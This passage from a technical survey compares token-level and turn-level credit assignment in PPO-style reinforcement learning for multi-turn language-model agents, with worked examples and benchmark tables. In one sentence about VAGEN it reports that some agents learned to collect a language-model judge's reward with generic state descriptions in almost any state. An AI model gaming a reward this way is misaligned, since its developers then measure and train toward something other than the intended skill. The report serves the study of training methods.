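Zhou and colleagues prove that if F is complete for token-level backups, it is also complete for utterance-level backups. The utterance-level requirement is therefore weaker, because the utterance-level critic never has to represent the results of backups in the middle of a reply.

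The second lemma is about how well the stored data cover what the current policy does. It uses the coefficient

C = max d(s, a) / ν(s, a)

where d is how often the current policy reaches a state and takes an action, and ν is how often the same pair occurs in the data. C is the same at both levels. Suppose "Which size?" makes up 25 per cent of the opening replies in an archive and 60 per cent of those from the current model, a ratio of 2.4. If the current model starts with "Which" 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the archive, the ratio for that first token is only 1.74. The largest ratio belongs to the complete reply, so dividing it into tokens does not change C. The huge number of possible utterances does not by itself increase the amount of coverage that an utterance-level critic needs.

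The figure of 7.6 says less about actual critics than it seems to. It compares two upper limits on the error, and a critic with a higher limit can still make smaller errors. Zhou and colleagues say that the advantage holds in the worst case. Even the limits are not exact. If every reply had a single token, the two critics would be identical, but the formula gives a ratio of 0.95 instead of 1. The version in the paper's appendix has another factor of L^(1/4) in one term at the token level, which could raise the ratio to about 21. (The last line of the proof has 1 − γ where the token level requires 1 − γ^(1/L). Taken literally, it would reverse the result, but the theorem itself has the correct term.)

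The proof also pads every reply to the maximum length. This makes the two discounts match exactly, but "Which size?" would count as 64 decisions when the model made only two or three. A practical critic would skip the padding and have a much shorter chain. The theorem also assumes that both critics' function classes are complete. This is hard to check for a neural network, and if the token-level critic fails the condition, the theorem gives no bound on its error.

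The bounds are also hard to compare because the utterance-level bound concerns the advantage of a whole reply, while the token-level bound concerns the advantage of one token. Token advantages are usually smaller because they add up to the reply's advantage, so an error of the same size matters more. But errors in the values of partial replies cancel when the token advantages are summed. The theorem doesn't cover how these errors combine with the gradients, which affects the actor's update.

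Most other theoretical work on the two levels does not address how many conversations a token-level or utterance-level critic needs to become accurate. The proof for POAD instead shows that the best reply is the same at both levels, and Ma and colleagues show how credits for separate actions add up over a conversation.

The theorem also covers only one-step backups, so the factor of 7.6 does not apply to a method such as SAO, which trains its token-level critic on final returns.

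## Turn-level and token-level advantages in PPO

PPO can run GAE through a conversation token by token or reply by reply. Programs compute the weighted sum of the critic's errors with a recursion:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

As before, δₜ is the error rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). The calculation starts at the last step, where there is no later advantage to add, and works backwards.

### One lost sale, over tokens and over turns

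In the conversation where the shopping assistant asks "Which size?", the customer answers "Double" and the assistant recommends single beds, the assistant loses the sale and every reward is 0. Suppose the second reply is just "Single beds" and each word is one token. Suppose also that the critic predicts 0.6 before "Which", 0.8 before "size", 0.9 after the customer answers and 0.1 after "Single". Let γ be 1 and λ be 0.5. This λ is lower than usual, but it makes the effect visible within four tokens.

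Over tokens, working backwards:

- "beds": δ = 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so A = −0.1
- "Single": δ = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so A = −0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.85
- "size": δ = 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, so A = 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.85) = −0.325
- "Which": δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, so A = 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.325) = +0.0375

Over turns, the calculation needs only the two values that the critic gives before each reply:

- "Single beds": δ = 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so A = −0.9
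- "Which size?": δ = 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so A = 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.15

Both calculations assign most of the negative advantage to the second reply. The token-level version assigns it to "Single" and almost none to "beds", because the sale was already nearly lost after "Single". The turn-level version gives both words −0.9. It also gives a good question a slightly negative advantage in this conversation, but with an accurate critic, the question's advantage would still average +0.3 over many conversations.

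When λ = 1, the advantage is the final return minus the critic's value. "Which" then has an advantage of −0.6 and "Single" has −0.9, the same as their whole replies have at the turn level. The token-level and turn-level advantages then differ only for the words after the first in each reply.

### Two kinds of token-level PPO

"Token-level PPO" can mean two different calculations, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. VETTA, by Chen and colleagues, uses the name PPO\* for the version that carries GAE across replies, as in the example above. The version it calls PPO copies the reward for the whole episode to the last token of every reply, then runs GAE within each reply separately.

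In the lost sale, "size" is the last token of its reply, so the separate calculation gives it an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for any λ. The calculation doesn't use the critic's value of 0.9 after "Double", which is evidence that the question worked.

| Token | Value before it | GAE across replies | GAE inside each reply | GAE over turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which" | 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
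| "size" | 0.8 | −0.33 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| "Single" | 0.9 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.90 |
| "beds" | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

Copying the reward makes the credit noisier in this example but doesn't bias it. With an accurate critic, "size" would average +0.1 under both token-level versions. The extra noise arises because GAE inside each reply is a Monte Carlo method with respect to later replies, so the credit for an early question depends on everything that happens afterwards.

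Giving every reply the final reward at its own end helps in long conversations, because the reward is never more than one reply away. With 20 replies of 15 tokens and λ at 0.95, the final result reaches the conversation's first token with a weight of about 0.49, compared with almost zero when GAE runs across all 300 tokens. However, a discount factor below 1 then no longer penalizes delay between replies.

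If γ and λ are both 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the two versions are identical. A comparison between "token-level" and "turn-level" PPO therefore needs to specify γ and λ as well as the unit.

### How Turn-PPO works

Li and colleagues developed Turn-PPO for agents that work over several turns. The critic is a language model with an added output for values, and reads the whole conversation in one pass. Turn-PPO uses the critic's prediction only at the last token of each message from the user or environment, just before the model replies. It computes GAE over these values and applies the resulting advantage to the whole reply. The critic learns to predict the discounted return from that turn onwards. Training takes the same amount of compute as token-level PPO, because the networks process the same text and only the loss changes.

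Li and colleagues argue that a token-level critic makes the advantages less accurate because it has to handle both single-token steps and jumps over whole blocks of outside text. In their view, this mixture pushes the critic towards an averaged value.

The paper does not test this explanation separately. It does not measure how well either critic predicts outcomes, and its evidence is that agents trained with Turn-PPO earned more reward. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to keep γ and λ at 1 in token-level PPO. At those settings, the usual critic target is the final return at every position, and the value of the next state cancels out. Whether the next state adds one token or a whole page should therefore not affect the target.

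A token-level critic could still be worse for another reason. If replies are hundreds of tokens long, nearly all of its training loss comes from positions in the middle of a reply, while the turn-level critic trains only on the state before each reply. Comparing the two critics' errors on those states would test this directly.

Turn-PPO also changes how PPO clips its updates. PPO computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once the ratio leaves a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction. Token-level PPO clips each token separately, while Turn-PPO clips the whole reply, using the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token in a 100-token reply becomes 1 per cent more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, but the reply's ratio is about 2.7. If the reply has a positive advantage, it then has no further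 effect on the update. At the same 1 per cent increase, a reply of only 19 tokens would cross the limit. Li and colleagues observed much more clipping with Turn-PPO in Sokoban, and think it makes training smoother by blocking updates from replies whose probability has changed a lot. Clipping has no effect on the first update from each batch, because the two policies are still identical. In their main experiments, each batch was large enough for four updates, so clipping could affect the other three.

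### Scores in a shop and a puzzle

Li and colleagues trained open-weight Qwen models on two tasks, WebShop and Sokoban. WebShop is a simulated online shop that Zhou and colleagues also used for ArCHer. In one sample attempt, the agent took five turns to search for a hoodie, open a product page, choose a size, choose a colour and buy the hoodie. It received no reward for the first four turns and 0.8 for the last. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, and a wrong push may be impossible to undo. Each move incurs a small penalty, and the main reward comes at the end.

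The scores are average rewards. "Crash" means that training failed.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

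The clearest difference is between GRPO and either kind of PPO. GRPO training collapsed in three of the five settings, and token-level PPO was enough to prevent this. In the WebShop setting with reasoning, the team tried to prevent the collapse by no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and by removing the penalty for moving away from the original model, but neither change helped. Using more tasks with fewer attempts at each only delayed the collapse. They blame GRPO's use of the same advantage for every turn and the noise in estimates based on a few samples.

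Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO in all five settings, but even if the settings were independent, one method or the other would win all five by chance one time in 16. The WebShop gains were only 0.01 to 0.03, and Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, random seeds or error bars, so differences this small could easily come from chance. The Sokoban gains of about 19 and 29 per cent are more convincing, especially as they appeared with two sizes of model. In a rerun by Chen and colleagues, token-level PPO with GAE across replies beat Turn-PPO on WebShop but lost on the three other tasks.

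Li and colleagues also varied γ and λ for Turn-PPO on WebShop, using Qwen3 with reasoning, and preferred γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. At the turn level, these values reduce the weight of an error four turns later to about 63 per cent. They say that token-level PPO must keep both at 1 because the weight would decay much faster over tokens, although SAO's length-adjusted λ avoids this problem.

### Separating the changes

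Turn-PPO differs from token-level PPO in where the critic learns values, how much text shares an advantage, and how much text PPO clips together. The settings of γ and λ may also differ, since the paper does not state which values produced the Turn-PPO scores in the table. If they were the preferred values, Turn-PPO also benefited from a less noisy estimate of the advantage. The Sokoban gains therefore support the combination but don't show which change helped. An experiment that kept the turn-level critic and its advantages but clipped each token separately could have isolated the effect of turn-level clipping.

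Li and colleagues cite two other projects as having found that turn-level PPO typically works better. Neither tests the same change.

One of them, ST-PPO, keeps the critic and GAE at the token level and changes the probability ratio. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, describe the method, which they renamed SO-PPO in a revision of October 2026. Every token in a reply shares a single ratio, the geometric mean of the individual ones:

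w = exp( (1/L) × Σᵢ [log π_new(aᵢ) − log π_old(aᵢ)] )

Here L is the number of tokens, and each probability depends on all the text before that token. If every token becomes 1 per cent more likely, w is 1.01 regardless of the reply's length. Turn-PPO's basic formula multiplies the ratios without correcting for length, so clipping whole replies is much stricter there.

The shared ratio also changes the credit. Each token's log-probability now affects the ratio for the entire reply, so its gradient depends on the advantages of all the tokens in the reply. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues prove that, where no clipping occurs, every token gets the average advantage of its reply. In the lost sale, both words of the question would get −0.14, and both words of "Single beds" would get −0.48. The critic's estimates show that "Single" was the mistake, but the update doesn't use this distinction. Changing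 only the ratio therefore turns token-level credit into a kind of turn-level credit, and an experiment on clipping has to take this into account.

They developed the method after watching token-level PPO fail while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions using a search engine. Between steps 250 and 300 of a failed run, the critic's advantages became erratic and the share of valid search commands collapsed. The gradient then exploded. Most of the clipped tokens in samples from that period were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search command, rather than meaningful words. Once the model stopped writing these symbols correctly, it could no longer search.

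With the shared ratio, the gradient was several orders of magnitude smaller and did not explode. But the success rate still dropped sharply at times, and the model's performance did not stay at its peak. The team therefore added a second change, which shrinks an update when clipping has removed much of the gradient. In results averaged over three runs, the complete method stayed stable on two sets of questions, while ordinary PPO collapsed.

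The second change seems to account for much of this stability. When the team added it to GRPO without the shared ratio, training was also stable, and the model averaged 55.3 per cent on five sets of medical questions, compared with 53.9 for the full PPO method. GRPO already gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so this result doesn't test token-level credit, but it does show that training can be stable with PPO-style clipping applied to each token separately.

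### Turn-level PPO in games

The other project, *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), trains its critic at the turn level but includes no token-level PPO for comparison. It introduces a collection of training environments and uses eight of them to compare turn-level PPO with methods that have no critic. These include GRPO, REINFORCE, and a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average return of all the turns in a batch and divides by their standard deviation.

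Turn-level PPO achieved the highest return in Sudoku, a long game with a reward at each turn. GRPO did worse there because it gave every turn the same advantage. However, turn-level PPO performed poorly in Minesweeper. Liu and colleagues attribute both results to the critic, which can be very useful when it is accurate but is hard to train reliably. Normalized REINFORCE, which has no critic, matched or beat PPO and GRPO across the eight environments. A turn-level critic is therefore not always worth training, even in games where later turns matter.

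They used a λ of 0.95 for PPO and a discount factor of 0.9 per turn in the games. A separate experiment with the normalized REINFORCE shows how the discount can help. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With a γ of 0.9, it learned to halve the remaining range each time, which is the best strategy. With a γ of 0.999, finishing sooner earned little extra reward, and in one sample game the model used all ten guesses and repeated a number. The standard version of GRPO for whole conversations cannot create this incentive through γ, because it sums the rewards and gives every turn the same advantage. Teams that use it often limit the number of turns instead.

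### Turn-level advantages without a critic

GRPO can also give different turns different advantages if separate attempts pass through the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses this idea in a method called GiGPO. GiGPO keeps GRPO's comparison between whole attempts at a task. It also looks for states that occur more than once, which it calls anchor states, and compares the actions the model took there. In WebShop, for instance, three attempts may reach the same page of results, where one clicks the first item, one the second and one "Next Page". If their returns from that point are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the actions get +0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 before any rescaling. This average acts as an estimate of V, so the calculation resembles Q minus V with sampled returns in place of a critic. The final advantage, in the notation of *State2State*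 (2026), is

A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

where Aᴱ compares whole attempts, Aˢ compares actions in the same state, and ω sets the weight of the second part. GiGPO needs no extra attempts for this, because it reuses the ones that GRPO already collects.

GiGPO depends on finding matching steps in different attempts. According to *TAPO* (2026), it groups steps by what the environment shows, so two attempts can match even if they reached a page by different routes. This makes matches more common, but it can also treat different situations as equal, such as when one agent has only two actions left and the page doesn't display the limit. Liu and colleagues note that if every observation is unique, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO over whole attempts. This seriously limits it in open conversation, because two customers who want the same bed will rarely describe it in exactly the same words.

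## Combining credit for the utterance with credit for its tokens

Turn-level advantages can pass credit for a late sale back to an early question in a few steps, while token-level advantages can give different credit to different words in that question. Several recent methods use both. They pass the turn's credit back through the reply's tokens, average the two advantages, or let each token's credit vary around the turn's credit.

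### Passing the turn's credit back through the reply

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, run GAE in two stages for agents that work from images. The first stage covers whole turns. The error for turn t is

δₜ = rₜ + γ_turn V(after reply t + 1) − V(after reply t)

and GAE adds up these errors, with a separate λ_turn, into a turn advantage. The second stage works backwards through each reply. The last token gets the turn advantage, and every earlier token i gets

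Aᵢ = γ_token V(after token i) − V(before token i) + γ_token λ_token Aᵢ₊₁

along with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Turn-PPO subtracts the value before the reply, but VAGEN subtracts the value after it, which already reflects how good the reply is. VAGEN's turn advantage therefore measures whether the rest of the conversation went better or worse than the critic predicted at that point. The second stage accounts for the reply's own quality through the changes in value from token to token. As written, the formulas give the last token no credit for its own contribution, which does little harm if that token only marks the end of the reply.

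The two stages reduce the number of steps between a late result and an early token. In the dialogue of 20 replies with 15 tokens each, with both λs at 0.95 and no discounting, the last turn's error reaches the first token after 19 turn steps and 14 token steps, so its weight is about 0.18 instead of almost zero.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on five tasks, including Sokoban, controlling a robot arm and redrawing an image as code. The average score was 0.76 with ordinary token-level GAE and 0.82 with the complete VAGEN system. The largest gain was in Sokoban, from 0.61 to 0.79. However, the complete system also rewards the agent for correctly describing the current and next state, with another language model as the judge. Only the drawing task used two-stage GAE without this reward, and its score rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

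Wang and colleagues found that training with two-stage GAE alone gave "significant but inconsistent gains" and risked instability when intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. When they added the judge's reward, some agents learned to earn it in almost any state by writing generic descriptions.

### Averaging the two advantages

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, take a simpler approach. Their method, HyGAE, calculates the turn and token advantages separately and mixes them:

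A = α A_turn + (1 − α) A_token

At α = 0 this is token-level PPO, and at α = 1 every token gets its turn's advantage. The default is 0.5.

With exact values and matching discounts, utterance-level and token-level credit produce the same average update, and so does any mixture of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a per-turn discount of γᴸ, where γ is the discount per token and L is the number of tokens in the reply. Under the same condition, the state before a reply has the same value at both levels, so one critic can serve both. HyGAE trains this critic on a mixture of the turn-level and token-level returns, and adjusts the turn's return at each token for the rewards still to come within the reply. When the researchers instead gave every token in a reply the same turn return, training collapsed.

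The lost sale from the previous section shows how the methods differ. The critic's values are the same as before, with λ at 0.5 and γ at 1. For VAGEN, the calculation adds a closing marker to each reply and a value of 0 after "Single beds".

| Token | GAE across tokens | GAE over turns | VAGEN | HyGAE, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which" | +0.04 | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| "size" | −0.33 | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
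| "Single" | −0.85 | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| "beds" | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

In such a short conversation, VAGEN assigns almost the same credit as ordinary token-level GAE. HyGAE still assigns the most blame to "Single", but "beds" gets half of the turn's blame.

HyGAE averaged 0.91 over ten tests with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 0.81 for token-level PPO. About four fifths of this gap came from two tests, Sokoban and one version of a street-navigation task. The researchers also varied α on three tasks.

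| Task | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Robot arm | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

An equal mixture did best each time, but the robot-arm scores are hard to explain because mixtures of 25 and 75 per cent did much worse than both an equal mixture and no turn credit at all. Differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The last column is also doubtful as a control, because Zhang and colleagues may have copied its scores from the VAGEN paper instead of running the turn-only version in their own program. The scores match that paper's Turn-PPO scores to two decimal places, as do HyGAE's other Turn-PPO scores on the tasks that the two papers share.

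On Sokoban, token-level PPO solved 58 per cent of puzzles with a spread of 21 points between runs, while HyGAE solved 82 per cent with a spread of 7. Combining utterance and token credit therefore seems to make training more reliable, at least on this task.

Their theory explains the gain less clearly. It derives upper bounds on each estimator's error, with a lower bound on bias at the turn level and a lower one on variance at the token level. The difference in bias disappears at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models. The variance bounds also allow for errors within a reply that all go in the same direction. With exact values, these errors are uncorrelated, so the turn-level variance would be far below its bound.

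### Letting tokens vary around the turn's credit

VETTA, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps the turn advantage whole and uses the token advantages only for differences within a reply. It subtracts their average over the reply before adding them:

A = A_turn + α × (A_token − average of A_token in the reply)

The term in brackets averages to zero over the tokens in each reply, so their average credit always equals the turn advantage. The parameter α scales the differences in credit between tokens and can exceed 1.

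The two advantages come from separate outputs of one critic, and each output has its own training target. To save computation, the critic keeps only the first two of the language model's layers (28 or 36 in total, depending on the model).

Suppose the shopping assistant asks "Which size and colour?" and the customer then buys a bed, giving a final return of 1. Each word counts as one token, and the critic predicts values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 before the four words. VETTA sets the token-level γ and λ to 1, so each token's advantage is the final return minus the value predicted before that word. Suppose also that the turn advantage is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4.

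| Token | Value before it | Token advantage | After subtracting the average | VETTA, α = 1 | VETTA, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which" | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.225 | +0.625 | +1.075 |
| "size" | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.025 | +0.425 | +0.475 |
| "and" | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.075 | +0.325 | +0.175 |
| "colour" | 1.0 | 0 | −0.175 | +0.225 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0.825 | +0.175 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

If VETTA added three times the token advantages without centring them, the average credit would rise from 0.4 to 0.925. Centring keeps the average at 0.4. But at α = 3, "colour" gets negative credit in a reply that worked, although nothing was wrong with the word.

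This happens because subtracting the average cancels out the final return. Chen and colleagues show that this leaves the reply's average value minus the value before the token, here 0.825 − 1.0 for "colour". If the customer had left without buying, the turn advantage would fall to −0.6, but the four centred numbers would be the same. They depend on where the critic's prediction rises and falls, and a token late in an improving reply scores low because most of the improvement has already happened. In one successful attempt at a household task, the word "from" in a correct command to pick up a book had a centred term of −0.695.

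Chen and colleagues point out that credits can sum to zero and still change the model. For replies of a fixed length L and an exact critic, the effect is easy to work out. The choice of token j can change only the L − j values that come after it in the reply's average. On average, the centred term therefore repeats a fraction (L − j)/L of the ordinary update for that token. Together with the turn advantage, VETTA multiplies the ordinary update by

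1 + α(L − j)/L

At α = 3, this factor is nearly 4 at the start of a long reply and 1 at its last token. VETTA therefore gives extra weight to early decisions, and its average update is no longer the plain policy gradient.

It can also remove noise. In the two-word question from earlier, turn credit gives "size" +0.3 and "colour" +0.1, both of which include an irrelevant +0.2 from "Which". The centred term is −0.1 for either second word. With α = 2, the credits become +0.1 and −0.1, which are exactly the token advantages.

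### VETTA's scores on four tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Sokoban and the text-only Qwen2.5-7B on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The dense version of Sokoban adds small rewards and penalties along the way, while the sparse version gives a task reward only at the end. The token-level PPO here runs GAE across replies. The table gives success rates in per cent.

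| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, sparse reward | 28.6 | 63.8 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, dense reward | 60.9 | 47.7 | 29.2 | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

Moving from tokens to turns made a much larger difference here than adding token credit to the turns. VETTA solved about nine more of the 128 Sokoban puzzles than Turn-PPO with sparse reward, and fewer than three more with dense reward.

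The other two tasks used 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the larger model reached 95.5 per cent with VETTA and 94.3 with Turn-PPO. On WebShop, the order of the single-level methods reversed. Token-level PPO was slightly ahead of Turn-PPO with the smaller model and further ahead with the larger one. With the larger model, token-level PPO reached 74.8 per cent and VETTA reached 76.0. Neither level was consistently better, but VETTA had the highest overall success rate in every setting.

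The error bars in these experiments give little indication of whether the methods would rank in the same order if they were trained again. Chen and colleagues tested one trained model three times on each task, with different random seeds for choosing its words, except on ScienceWorld, where they tested it once. These tests don't measure differences between training runs, which can be large. In the HyGAE experiments, a token-level PPO run one standard deviation below the Sokoban average would score about 37 per cent, close to the 35.4 in the table. The two projects used the same base model, though their boards and rewards may differ.

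In the HyGAE paper's Sokoban results, token-level PPO also scored higher than Turn-PPO, at 0.59 against 0.38. Changing the action unit added 43 points in one project and lost 21 in another, so its effect must depend heavily on other parts of the training program.

One such part is the critic's size, which was two layers in VETTA and full depth in the PPO baselines. When Chen and colleagues gave VETTA's credit rule a 28-layer critic, success was lower on both ALFWorld and WebShop, so the small critic may account for some of VETTA's lead. It cannot account for all of it, because mixed credit also beat both single-level methods when all three used full-depth critics. The small critic also took 8 seconds per training step on WebShop instead of 92.

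### Changing only the credit

The team tested the credit rule more directly on WebShop, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, two-layer critic and token-by-token clipping each time. Both versions that add the advantages used α = 3.

| Credit for the actor | Values the critic learned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token | Turn and token | 72.8% |
| Turn plus uncentred token | Turn and token | 55.0% |
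| Token only | Turn and token | 67.4% |
| Turn only | Turn and token | 59.8% |
| Token only | Token | 44.8% |
| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% |

The first four rows support VETTA's formula. Centring added nearly 18 points, and the centred combination beat either level alone. The uncentred version is a weak baseline, though, because tripling the token advantages also triples any noise they share across a reply. The table does not include HyGAE, whose average credit would not grow in this way because its weights add up to 1.

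The last two rows make the result less clear. With the same rule for crediting the actor, token-only credit scored 67.4 per cent when the critic also learned turn values and 44.8 when it did not. Learning turn values may have improved the critic's shared layers, so part of VETTA's gain could come from critic training rather than from combining two advantages. Turn-only credit showed the opposite effect, scoring lower when the critic also learned token values. Its better version scored 68.0, which is 4.8 points below VETTA, or 24 of the 500 test tasks. Each row comes from one training run and one test seed, so a repeat could shrink or reverse that gap.

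VETTA's result also depends on α. On WebShop, raising α from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 59.7 per cent, which was no better than turn-only credit with the same critic, to 73.8 per cent. On ALFWorld, the same change lowered success from 91.9 to 79.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues used 3 for WebShop, 1 for ALFWorld and Sokoban, and 0.25 for ScienceWorld. They suggest that turns in ALFWorld already give clear signs of progress, while WebShop's searches and product choices benefit more from distinguishing tokens. That is plausible, but a developer would have to find α for a new task by trial.

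The VETTA paper also compared designs for the critic. On WebShop, two separate small critics reached 58.4 per cent, one critic with a single output reached 65.0, and VETTA's shared critic with two outputs reached 72.8. These results are compatible with HyGAE's single value function. VETTA discounts turns by 0.95 and tokens not at all, so for a reward ten turns away one target is about 0.6 of the other, and a single output cannot fit both. HyGAE uses discounts that make the two values agree.

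### Which words the customer's answer explains

In VETTA, the critic determines how credit varies within a reply. FACTOR, the method of Ma and colleagues, first sets the credit for the whole action using the critic's undiscounted one-step error. It then determines how credit varies within the reply from a second reading of it, after the outcome is known.

To train the critic, the program returns to two saved points in an attempt and plays four short continuations from each. A *teacher*, which is a frozen copy of the current model, then reads the action again with the environment's response already in view. For each token, FACTOR calculates how much this changes the log-probability:

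Δᵢ = log π(tokenᵢ, response seen) − log π(tokenᵢ, response not seen)

If the action's credit is positive, tokens with a higher Δ get a larger share. If it is negative, tokens with a lower Δ get more of the blame. The weight of token i is

wᵢ = (1 − η) + η × L × softmax(±Δᵢ)

where η limits the teacher's influence, L is the number of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The sign is that of the action's credit, and the weights average 1.

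Suppose "Which size?" has a credit of +0.3 and the customer answers "Double". A teacher that has seen this answer assigns "size" a higher probability, so let Δ be 1 for "size" and 0 for "Which". With η at 0.5, the weights are about 1.23 and 0.77, and the credits are +0.37 and +0.23. If the question had a credit of −0.3, "Which" would get the more negative credit. Δ measures how closely a word is connected with the response that followed, which may not match how much the word helped.

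Ma and colleagues tested the connection by replacing tokens. In actions with positive credit, replacing high-weight tokens lowered the return by 13.7 points more than replacing low-weight ones. The weights therefore seem to identify words that matter, although some replacements can disrupt a command more than others.

The evidence for FACTOR is firmer than the evidence for VETTA because it comes from three training runs per task. The comparison method, SERL, uses a similar teacher but starts from one advantage for the entire attempt and lets the teacher change an action's average credit. FACTOR did better in all nine pairs of runs. The last two columns show the results when each part of the method is removed.

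| Task | SERL | FACTOR | Same credit for every action | Same weight for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 89.8% | 92.0% | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| WebShop | 80.0% | 82.4% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 44.7% | 48.9% | 45.4% | 46.8% |

Giving actions different credit mattered on all three tasks. Token weights helped on two tasks and made no real difference on ALFWorld. However, the token weights were active for only 39 of the 150 training steps, so they had less time to show an effect than the action-level credit did.

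FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times the training time. SERL still performed worse when given the same computing time. But FACTOR has to return to earlier states and continue from them several times, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible in a conversation with a real customer once they have answered.

### How few tokens are actions

FACTOR applies its weights only to the command that the environment executes. The reasoning before it, which is usually much longer, gets the advantage computed for the whole attempt. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven this division is in text that untrained agents generated.

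| Task | Model size | Tokens generated | Share that are actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 3 billion | 240 | 2.6% |
| Sokoban | 3 billion | 202 | 3.9% |
| WebShop | 3 billion | 2,133 | 7.3% |
| Sudoku | 1.5 billion | 397 | 14.2% |

Across all eight combinations of task and model size, the command's share of the tokens ranged from 2.6 to 15.3 per cent. If every token has equal weight, most terms in the update therefore concern reasoning. VETTA's centring makes the token terms average zero over the whole reply, but the few that belong to the command can still all be positive or all negative.

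He and colleagues then looked for a sign of which tokens are worth training on. They used a frozen copy of the model to calculate an *energy* for each position:

E = −log Σ exp(f_v)

where f_v is the model's raw score for word piece v and the sum covers the vocabulary. They treat high energy as a sign of uncertainty. For each Sokoban prompt, they compared the average energy with how much the reward varied between attempts. The correlation was +0.54 for action tokens and close to zero for reasoning tokens or the whole text.

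They call this an action bottleneck, and their method, ActFocus, shifts training towards the commands. It leaves the advantages alone and multiplies each token's part of the loss by a weight:

- reasoning token: w = α
- action token: w = 1 + β × sigmoid((E − μ)/σ)

Here α is at most 1, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the energy over the action tokens in the batch. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program divides the loss by the sum of the weights, so the size of the loss stays about the same. In the Sokoban example, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the actions' share of the total weight from 4 to 29 per cent, even with β at 0.

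With PPO, ActFocus raised success on Sokoban from 26.2 to 37.5 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model. The share of WebShop attempts that bought a matching product rose from 22.7 to 36.7 per cent. The average gain was 35 points with GRPO and 17 with PPO. Without ActFocus, GRPO does not distinguish between the tokens of an attempt.

Reasoning tokens could still be important despite this correlation, because it compares prompts, and an average over about 190 reasoning tokens could hide a few decisive ones. An agent that writes "the box is to my left" when it is on the right may have settled on the wrong move before it begins the command. In that case, an accurate token-level critic would attribute most of the failure to the mistaken word. Energy is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because adding the same constant to all of the model's raw scores changes E but not the probabilities.

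The experiments with different weights suggest that both parts of a reply need training. On WebShop, reducing the weight on reasoning without using energy raised success from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent, half of the full gain, but removing reasoning from the loss eventually made training collapse. The best α was 0.3 on WebShop and 0.1 on Sokoban. He and colleagues attribute the difference to agents having more need to rewrite searches and compare products on WebShop. VETTA's formula instead tends to give reasoning more weight, because it emphasizes early tokens and agents usually write their reasoning first. Both methods still improved results on WebShop and Sokoban, but neither paper compares the two.

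## Hierarchies that choose a goal or strategy before the words

An agent that reasons before it writes a command often makes a plan there, but the methods discussed so far treat that plan as ordinary text. A hierarchical policy makes the plan a separate decision. Its upper level chooses a goal, a strategy or a numerical code, and its lower level writes words that depend on the choice. (ArCHer makes no such choice, because its upper level is only a critic.)

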